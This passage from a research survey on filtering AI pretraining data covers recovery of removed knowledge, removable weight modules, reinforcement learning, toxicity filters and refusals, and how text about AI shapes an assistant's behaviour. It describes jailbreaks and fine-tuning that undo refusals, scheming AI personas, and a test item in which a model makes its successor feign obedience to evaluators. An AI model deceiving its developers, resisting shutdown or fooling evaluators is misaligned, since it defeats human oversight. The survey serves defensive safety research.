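Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to recover what was filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for loss on viral proteins, and they note the contradiction.

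Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams scaled up pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose recovery always took 1 million tokens. As a share of pretraining text, that would fall to a tenth for a model with ten times the weights and ten times the text, but it would not change if both models had the same amount of text.

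This cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of tokens needed for recovery also changed. Restoring a protein model with 150 million weights took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs, while restoring one with 650 million took at least 4.1. The larger model uses only about four times as much computation per token, so it must have needed at least twice as many tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical models, by contrast, the number of tokens needed after filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, as the models grew ninefold. The wider gap outweighed the faster learning for proteins, whereas the two effects roughly cancelled out for medical text.

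*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that larger filtered models regained less of the missing ability when every model was retrained on the same small sample, about half a million tokens per subject. But the larger models had also received more pretraining, so the sample was a smaller share of it. The test shows what an attacker with very little text could do, but it doesn't establish how much text a full recovery would take.

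In absolute terms, recovery took more computation in larger models, both protein and medical, because they use more computation per token. All of these results come from models with at most 5 billion weights.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Instead of filtering a subject out, a developer can confine it to weights that can be deleted after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the basic technique, which controls which weights each piece of text can change. In its simplest form, the update for weight k becomes

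w′ₖ = wₖ − η mₖ(x) gₖ

where gₖ is the gradient for that weight and mₖ(x) is a switch that depends on the text x. If the switch is 1, the weight learns from the text as usual. If it is 0, the weight stays as it is.

Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. During training on some of the text labelled as other subjects, the team set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining, unlabelled text could change all the weights. After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

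Restoring what was filtered out of the resulting model took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for the model trained with the strict filter. The main drawback was that reaching a given level of general ability took about 5% or 6% more computation.

The reserved weights also store most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about the subject, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, where they wanted to remove Spanish but left 144 million tokens of it unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter using the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

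*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tested a related design on more realistic subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. When half the training data had no labels, the filtered models had the same loss on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. Models with removable modules had the same loss as the ordinary model 60% of the way through. When all the data had labels, the two methods worked about equally well and were about equally hard to undo with the half-million-token sample.

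Unlike filtering, removable weights also let a developer get versions of the model with and without the subject from a single training run. Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 versions, and the researchers found that switching on several at once did not weaken any of them.

This flexibility creates a risk that a filtered model does not have. The complete weights still contain knowledge of the dangerous subject, so someone who steals them can use that knowledge without retraining the model. A developer who releases such a model openly must delete the module from the published file, because anyone who downloads the file could turn a disabled module back on.

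The developer also has to set up the separation before pretraining begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge out of a finished model and into new, removable parts. When the researchers used only the masking rule from Shilov and colleagues, the model still answered 68.4% of the WMDP questions correctly after they deleted those parts. The rule stops the old weights from learning more about the subject, but it doesn't remove what they already contain. Less of that knowledge remained when the researchers added two techniques that weaken it in the old weights and steer hazardous text towards the new parts.

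## What reinforcement learning can add to a base model

In the recovery tests, filtered models were trained on the kind of text they had missed. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that text, only problems and a way to score the answers. If it could build any ability from nothing, filtering would achieve little, because ordinary later training could restore what the model lacked. Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can build some skills from simpler ones, but that it depends heavily on what the model learned from earlier text.

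### Learning from graded attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several complete attempts at a problem. A program scores each attempt, for instance by checking the final answer or running the code, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the model can stumble on a strategy that appears in no example, and that training will reinforce the strategy if it scores well.

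Many researchers use a method called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem. If attempt i has score rᵢ, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training program computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Leaving out averaging and some safeguards, it then changes the weights by the rule

w′ = w + η Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ)

where p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to attempt yᵢ, and η is the learning rate, as before. If one attempt out of 64 succeeds, its A is about 7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13, so the successful attempt becomes more likely. If all 64 fail, they all have the average score, and the weights don't change.

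Reinforcement learning trains a model on text the model writes itself, whereas pretraining uses text the developer supplies. Reinforcement learning can therefore reinforce knowledge of a subject missing from the pretraining data only if the model first produces some of that knowledge itself.

### Why rare successes teach almost nothing

Suppose a correct answer needs five specialised terms in turn. An unfiltered model that gets each term right 40% of the time will write the whole answer about once in 100 attempts. A filtered model that gets each term right 6.25% of the time will write it about once in a million.

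The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, if each succeeds with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 64 attempts per problem, the chance of at least one success is 47% for the unfiltered model and 0.0064% for the filtered one. Across 10,000 such problems, the unfiltered model would have at least one success to learn from on about 4,700 problems, while the filtered model would probably have one on at most a single problem.

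Programs have learned the board game Go by reinforcement learning without studying any human games. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why a language model is unlikely to learn this way. A model writing text has vastly more possible moves than a Go player, so one that started from random weights would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes useful attempts common enough to learn from, but it also keeps those attempts close to what the model already knows.

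### Changing the earlier data

Several teams have tested this dependence by applying the same reinforcement learning to models with different earlier training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 3 billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

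Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while Llama seldom did either. The researchers took mathematical web pages that showed these habits, had another model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. A control version of Llama, trained on the same amount of rewritten mathematics without the habits, improved little.

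In another test, the team gave Llama example solutions to Countdown puzzles before reinforcement learning. Solutions with wrong answers helped as much as correct ones, provided they showed the right habits, so Llama had lacked a way of working rather than knowledge of arithmetic. These habits were infrequent even in the mathematical web text the team examined, and a quality filter that preferred polished solutions to rough working could unintentionally make them rarer.

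In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured how much earlier exposure is needed. They trained models with 100 million weights entirely on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems of 2 to 20 steps in one setting, but only two-step problems in a second. They varied how much of the second setting the models saw in pretraining, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both settings.

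Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 steps. If those percentages are shares of the 10 billion pretraining tokens, about 10 million tokens were too few and 100 million were enough. The threshold might be very different for a large model and a real subject. But the experiment suggests a weakness in filters that remove only advanced material, because the models needed only the simplest problems in the second setting to learn the hardest ones.

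*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared how extra data and extra size affect a model's gains from reinforcement learning. The study pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, another of the same size with 10 billion more tokens rich in mathematics, and a third with 4 billion weights on the original 50 billion tokens. The larger model started out better at competition mathematics than the original, but reinforcement learning did not improve it much more than it improved the original. The model with the extra mathematics gained substantially more than either of the others.

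### When an ingredient is missing

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) provides the clearest case of a complete omission. Each problem gave a five-digit string and a sequence of two to four steps that mixed two operations, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning, with 150 updates.

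| Training before reinforcement learning | Correct on the first attempt afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the first operation | 0% in all three models |
| The first operation, then 100 examples combining both | 0% in all three models |
| The first operation, then 300 examples combining both | 17%, 23% and 40% |
| Both operations, but never combined | 0%, 48% and 0% |

Models that had never seen the second operation learned nothing from reinforcement learning, but 300 examples of it were enough for them to start learning. Two of the three models that could perform both operations perfectly also learned nothing, because they never combined the operations correctly. The third, a Gemma model, did learn. It had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once when Qu gave it 64 attempts at each, and those rare successes were apparently enough for learning to start.

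*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result with chains of algebra problems. After a model had seen examples with two parts, reinforcement learning extended its skill to longer chains. Without those examples, the model did not improve, although it could solve each part separately.

These tasks are much simpler than anything a safety filter targets, and the amounts may not carry over. But they show that a developer who filters only pretraining data could undo the filtering with a small set of worked examples in a later training stage.

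### The case that it only sharpens

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. To tell the two apart, they often compare the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt with its coverage, the share it solves at least once in many attempts.

Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for one model, with 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems kept out of its training.

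| Reinforcement learning steps | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts, because training concentrates on approaches that already work. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. If training raises one to 60% and lowers the other to zero, average accuracy rises from 5% to 30%, but the number of problems the model can solve within 256 attempts falls from two to one.

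Given enough attempts, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems in a set of school mathematics questions.

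*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this view. It examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise coverage. Distillation could therefore also bring back knowledge that a filter had removed.

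### The case that it builds new skills

A model whose coverage falls may still have learned to solve new problems, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems during training. The model learned early on to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, first-attempt accuracy on two mathematics tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the fall in coverage may therefore come from training too long on problems the model can already solve.

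The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add a new skill comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots, so the language could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights failed all 128 attempts. Ordinary pass-or-fail reinforcement learning did not improve the model, as expected from the calculation above.

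The team then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. With this training, the model occasionally produced complete solutions, and the team switched back to pass-or-fail scoring. For about 450 steps the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The puzzles' strategy was new to the model, but the model already knew how to program, and the prompt presumably explained the new language. Partial credit also makes a reward more likely in the example with five specialised terms. A model that guesses each term correctly one time in 16 gets at least one right in more than a quarter of its attempts, so training can improve its guesses for each term separately. But this works only if the scoring program can recognise a partly correct answer.

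In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) wrote all the pretraining data, so they could trace where a new skill came from. Their model learned simple rules for shortening strings of letters, such as "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions would not fit within the length limit. The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. During reinforcement learning, the model found valid shortcuts such as "bae" to "a", which let it solve such problems within 16 attempts.

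During reinforcement learning, the model reliably found the shortcuts only when pretraining had shown it several shortening steps in a row. In a control experiment where such steps were about as common but less often consecutive, it did not reliably find them. A filter could therefore limit later learning by removing long worked procedures, even if it left every individual rule in the data.

The two sides' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of mathematics and programming problems, for which the base model could already produce a wide range of solutions. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiments, reinforcement learning did not improve coverage on problems like those in pretraining, but it did on slightly harder ones. The order of training also matters, since Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised coverage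 when applied directly to a base model and lowered it when applied after supervised fine-tuning.

### Results from larger models

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on models with 12 and 14 billion weights, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Coverage usually fell after reinforcement learning, especially in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the larger base model seldom succeeded, training on mathematics raised its coverage from 34% to 51%. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that training can produce such a gain by making a very rare strategy more common, without teaching the model a new one.

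*KARL* (2026) describes training GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model, as an agent that searches for information over many steps. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its best result from two attempts was better than the base model's best from 16. The gain is large, but Yue and colleagues' base models often needed many more than 16 attempts to catch up with their trained versions.

Developers now run far more attempts than most of these experiments used. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens in each training batch. If an attempt takes 20,000 tokens, a batch of 3 billion holds 150,000 attempts. In 1,000 such batches, a one-in-a-million success would occur about 150 times. If those successes shared a method, training could make that method more common and later successes more frequent, though successes on unrelated problems might teach the model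 little. Results from small models may therefore understate what large-scale training can rebuild.

### What this means for a filtered model

None of these experiments filtered a dangerous subject out of the training data and then tried to restore it with reinforcement learning, so the implications for safety filters are partly inference. Those implications differ for skills and facts.

Reinforcement learning can most easily rebuild a filtered skill when the remaining training text covers the skill's components, a program can score attempts with little compute, and partly correct attempts earn some reward. Hacking meets all three conditions because it draws on ordinary programming skills and a test system can check whether an attack worked or how far it got. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack exercises from Kimi K3.1 Pro's reinforcement learning is consistent with this reasoning.

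An isolated fact is harder to recover. If a million mutations are equally plausible, a model that has never read which one matters needs about a million guesses to find it, and each wrong guess provides almost no information about the right answer. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that behaviour this hard to reach requires new information, tools or ways of learning, not just a reward.

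The scoring program also needs a way to identify the right answer. If the trainer already has the answer, fine-tuning on text that states it is simpler than waiting for the model to guess it. If nobody involved has it, scoring may require laboratory experiments, which are far slower and more expensive than running code. Reinforcement learning therefore threatens filters aimed at skills a computer can test more than it threatens filters aimed at specialised biological facts.

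## Whether a model must have seen harmful text to refuse it

Many developers also filter out toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity, so that the model will not produce it. Filtering works less well for controlling what a model tends to do than for limiting what it knows. A model trained without hazardous science still lacks that knowledge after a good deal of further training. But after safety training, models trained without abusive text have sometimes been easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on it.

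### What toxicity filters cost

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found an early sign of the problem. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the remaining documents, which made up 61% of the data at the strictest threshold.

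The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. At the strictest threshold, their scores on general questions fell by an average of 2.7%, though having less data may explain some of that loss. But removing the 8% of the data with the lowest toxicity scores instead made the model the best at identifying toxicity on every test and raised its scores on general questions by 1.7%.

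Toxicity filters can also discard good writing. In another corpus the team examined, books contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources but also scored higher for quality. As with C4's blocklist, the filters are at particular risk of removing text in minority dialects. They also risk removing mentions of minority identities, according to two 2021 studies cited in the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023).

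### Adding abusive text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and deliberately added toxic text from 4chan, a largely unrestricted online forum. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the mix, depending on the model. They then had the models continue prompts from two test sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

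The base models generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose. The team then tried to suppress the toxicity, mainly by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text as it writes. The team also tried preference training on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Share of 4chan text | Method of suppression | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
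|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 0% | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

With weak steering or preference training, the model trained on 4chan text became less toxic than the clean model on both tests, at almost the same loss. The advantage was less consistent with heavier steering, which damages a model's general ability. At a similar loss of about 2.9, the 4chan model did much better than the clean model on ToxiGen and slightly worse on the other test. Supervised fine-tuning produced only a small advantage. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering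 began to rise again.

The team also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They used an automated search to find text that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, the search succeeded on 92 requests with the clean model and 77 with the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Training only on safe text

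In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues studied compliance with harmful requests rather than toxic language. They graded web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. After ordinary safety training, models with and without special pretraining refused nearly all harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tested them again, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

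| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All grades of web text | 38.8% |
| Only text graded 0 | 43.8% |
| Text graded 0, plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model does not learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. Only the first two rows test this directly, and they differ by just five percentage points. The other rows add text that demonstrates or explains the desired behaviour, which might help even if a model does not need to see the harmful originals.

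O'Brien and colleagues retested two of these models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this training. The filtered model was also substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They warn that results from such small models may not hold for large ones.

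### How exposure could help

Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model forms a more distinct representation of toxicity when it has read more toxic text. A model has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to represent them in, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The team measures the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j

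where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction overlaps with no other, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Steering the model 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units, so a developer can steer harder before the model's writing suffers.

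To test whether rare concepts are more entangled, the team trained tiny models that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. As the team added examples of the rarer patterns, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others. In the models with 1 billion weights, the team used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a text is toxic. Probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. That model also had more components on which probes were unusually accurate, and steering acts on the components where probes are most accurate. These results support the explanation, but do not prove that clearer representations made the model easier to control.

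Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that representing safe and harmful text more distinctly does not always make a model safer. They started with safe text and introduced rewritten harmful text, refusals and harm labels at different points in training. The earlier they did so, the better probes could separate safe text from harmful text. Under ordinary text generation, however, the base models that received this material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Introducing the material from the beginning worked best only with a generation method that used the harm labels to reject risky continuations. A model's ability to recognise harmful text may therefore help most when later training or the generation method uses it.

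### Learning to refuse medical questions

If models always needed exposure to a subject to refuse questions about it, filtering medical text out of the training data should make medical refusals harder to teach. Rathi and Radford tested this on their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models. They fine-tuned each model to refuse common health questions with a one-sentence reply and to answer non-medical requests normally. A Claude model then identified the refusals in each model's responses to new examples of both kinds. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

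The model trained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other requests notably more often. The model trained with medical tokens masked from the loss refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering produced a model that refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. So removing a subject can make refusal easier to teach, depending on how it is removed.

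Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to distinguish words it has been trained on from words it has not. This distinction does not work for toxic text, which mostly combines words the model has also seen in harmless contexts. In support of their explanation, their probes on the filtered models separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it harder to teach the model to refuse questions on one branch of medicine while answering those on another.

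The refusal test used ordinary questions, not jailbreaks or further fine-tuning designed to undo the refusals. It shows that the model can learn to refuse without having seen harmful text, but not that it would keep refusing under the attacks used in the toxicity studies.

### Facts and willingness

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best on precise knowledge. They propose that it does not work against propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to attempt harmful requests. A model can be rude using ordinary words, and it can comply with a request just by trying to answer.

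This hypothesis fits the results for biology, medicine and toxicity, but it was formed partly to explain results that were already known. The studies also used different filters, model sizes and attacks. None of them removed both kinds of text from the training data of otherwise matching models and then attacked the models in the same way. Toxicity filtering did make base models less toxic in experiments by Longpre and colleagues and by Li, Chen and colleagues.

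The distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because recognising abuse takes knowledge too. A model may need to know that an innocent-looking phrase is a coded insult to avoid it. Filtering may therefore remove knowledge in both cases. This is a safeguard when someone needs that knowledge to build a biological weapon, but filtering toxic text may remove knowledge the model itself needs to recognise what it should refuse.

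### Fraud, which needs both

Suppose someone asks a model to write messages persuading an elderly person to move their savings into a supposedly safe account. To write them, the model needs to be willing to help, able to write persuasively, and familiar with how banks contact customers. A filter could remove scam scripts and criminals' tutorials, but the model would still learn persuasion from advertisements, letters and novels. It could also learn how the scam works from public warnings by banks and police. Removing those warnings would make the model worse at alerting potential victims to suspicious messages.

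None of these studies filtered out fraud on its own, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, studied a similar problem in an artificial world of invented drugs and effects. They trained models with 135 million weights on statements about these drugs and effects. The models were allowed to say what a drug does, even if the effect was dangerous, because a patient might need to know, but not to name a drug that would cause a given dangerous effect, such as heart failure.

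The team first removed only the statements that went from a dangerous effect to a drug. The model could still infer the forbidden answers by reversing the permitted statements. It gave these answers in 30.6% of attacks that supplied the first word of its reply, and in 43.2% of tests after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every statement about a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero but cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

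A developer filtering out text about fraud would face the same choice, because a warning and a scam script can describe the same method. Filtering would help most with rare details, such as a weakness in one bank's identity checks. For more widely known methods, the developer would have to teach the model to recognise fraud and refuse to help with it.

### Rewriting and labelling instead of removing

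A developer can keep harmful text in the training data but change its form. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages to add context and explain the dangers. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a request, and based moral lessons on those dialogues. The rewritten pages alone came to more than 100 billion tokens.

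Rewriting harmful text is meant to preserve its facts, so it suits painful history better than virology, where the facts themselves may be dangerous. It also did not stop models from inferring forbidden answers in Li, Tang and colleagues' artificial world. When the researchers rewrote the forbidden statements to describe the effects as dangerous, the two attacks succeeded 43.0% and 62.0% of the time, more often than when they removed the statements.

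Another option is to label harmful text. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random points in it, so the model learned to associate the marker with harm. While the model writes, a program called SafeBeam compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. After fine-tuning on mathematics, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 30% when the team introduced the marker only after pretraining. But anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without SafeBeam.

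Li, Tang and colleagues instead put a "safe" or "unsafe" label after every short passage and taught the model to stop writing after an "unsafe" label. In the artificial world, this reduced the success rates of the two attacks to 7.6% and 2.2%, with no loss of accuracy on permitted questions. In models with 1.7 billion weights trained on real web text, adding the labels during pretraining as well as post-training raised the share of unsafe responses the models recognised from 80% to 91%.

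Labelling is also more useful to a company that hosts its own model than to one that releases the weights, because the protection depends on controlling how the model is fine-tuned and prompted. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model complied with 7% of harmful requests when the developer mixed in some safety examples and prompted the model to begin with a label. Without those two measures, it complied with 79.5%.

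Developers can combine these approaches with filtering, removing rare hazardous facts while keeping labelled or rewritten examples of abuse and deception. They can also teach safe behaviour separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training one copy of the pretrained model for safety and another for general ability, then training the final model to combine what the two learned. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic text about AI systems to the ordinary training data had only a marginal effect on general abilities.

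## How text about AI shapes an assistant's behaviour

Pretraining text includes novels about murderous computers, news about chatbots and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to write as an AI assistant. If the model behaves like the AIs described in its training text, the developer's choice of text about AI affects what the assistant does, even when that text contains no dangerous knowledge.

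### Self-fulfilling misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it acts on goals its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, proposed that a powerful model is more likely to adopt bad goals if it is trained to predict text about AIs that have them, such as stories and warnings about dangerous AI.

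The proposed mechanism starts from the way a base model predicts text. Knowing what kind of person is writing helps to predict the next word, so the model learns to imitate many characters. The instruction "You are an AI" leaves open which of them it should imitate. Roughly,

P(action | "You are an AI") = Σ P(character | "You are an AI") × P(action | character)

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of acting as a scheming machine, which misbehaves 90% of the time, and a 60% chance of acting as a dutiful assistant, which misbehaves 10% of the time. Overall, the model misbehaves 42% of the time. If training on extra text about dutiful assistants cuts the chance of the scheming machine to 10%, the rate falls to 18%, even though the model retains as much information about scheming as before.

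Existing text about AI could push a model towards good or bad behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that the real chatbots in pretraining data overwhelmingly behave well, while discussions of future superintelligent AI focus on misalignment.

Turner's hypothesis is about what a model tends to do. Some readers of the essay objected that a sufficiently capable AI would discover deception without reading about it, but that objection is about whether a model has learned that deception is possible. Turner called for experiments. Turner did not want people to stop discussing the risks, because their silence would make little difference among trillions of training tokens. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner describes the idea as still "pretty hypothetical".

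### Four versions of one model

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, reports the first controlled test. It compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of midtraining data. The first model, trained on unfiltered text, started from a pretrained model that O'Brien and colleagues had made for *Deep Ignorance*. The second trained without most text about AI. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's documents were about AIs that behaved badly, and the other's were about AIs that behaved well.

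The filter was a blunt blocklist that removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". In total, it removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. One of the flagged midtraining documents was a news story about a public discussion of the ethics of military AI. The team repeated some of the remaining text to replace what was removed.

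To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either give the successor the developers' goals or make it appear obedient to evaluators while staying loyal to the model's own values. Every question offered two such options. The team told the models that they were AIs and asked each question in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

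Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, podcasts and essays. For each one, the team generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaved well, and about as many in which it behaved badly. The documents included research papers, news stories and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

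| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random, or always chose the first option, would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is closer to no preference than to a settled preference for misbehaving. That model was also the most likely to favour an option because of its position. The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples do harm, because both scores are near 50%, and especially as the textbook questions showed no rise. Another version, which was trained on the bad examples only in a final 1 billion tokens, provides stronger evidence. It chose the misaligned option 73.5% of the time on the article questions and 67.9% on the textbook ones.

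### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

On the article questions, adding good examples lowered the misaligned rate by 36 percentage points, and filtering lowered it by 14. Doing both cut the rate to 4%, but after post-training the combination was only about two points better than good examples alone.

Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had been trained on almost no text about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so they also taught the model what to avoid. This resembles the finding that models trained on some toxic text can be easier to steer away from it. The filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of removing bad examples.

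In a forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, the team said it did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, because the resulting models would reason much less well about AI and be less useful for alignment research. Adding good examples did less harm, lowering the average score on seven general tests by two to four percentage points.

### After identical post-training

The team then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which included safety examples, and tested them with a prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On the article questions, the unfiltered model now chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, the filtered model 28% and the model with good examples 9%. The safety examples had not removed the differences caused by pretraining.

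Without that prompt, the model with good examples got slightly worse in post-training, going from 9% to 13%. The team attributes this to the safety examples mostly covering toxic language and dangerous requests, rather than deception or the pursuit of power.

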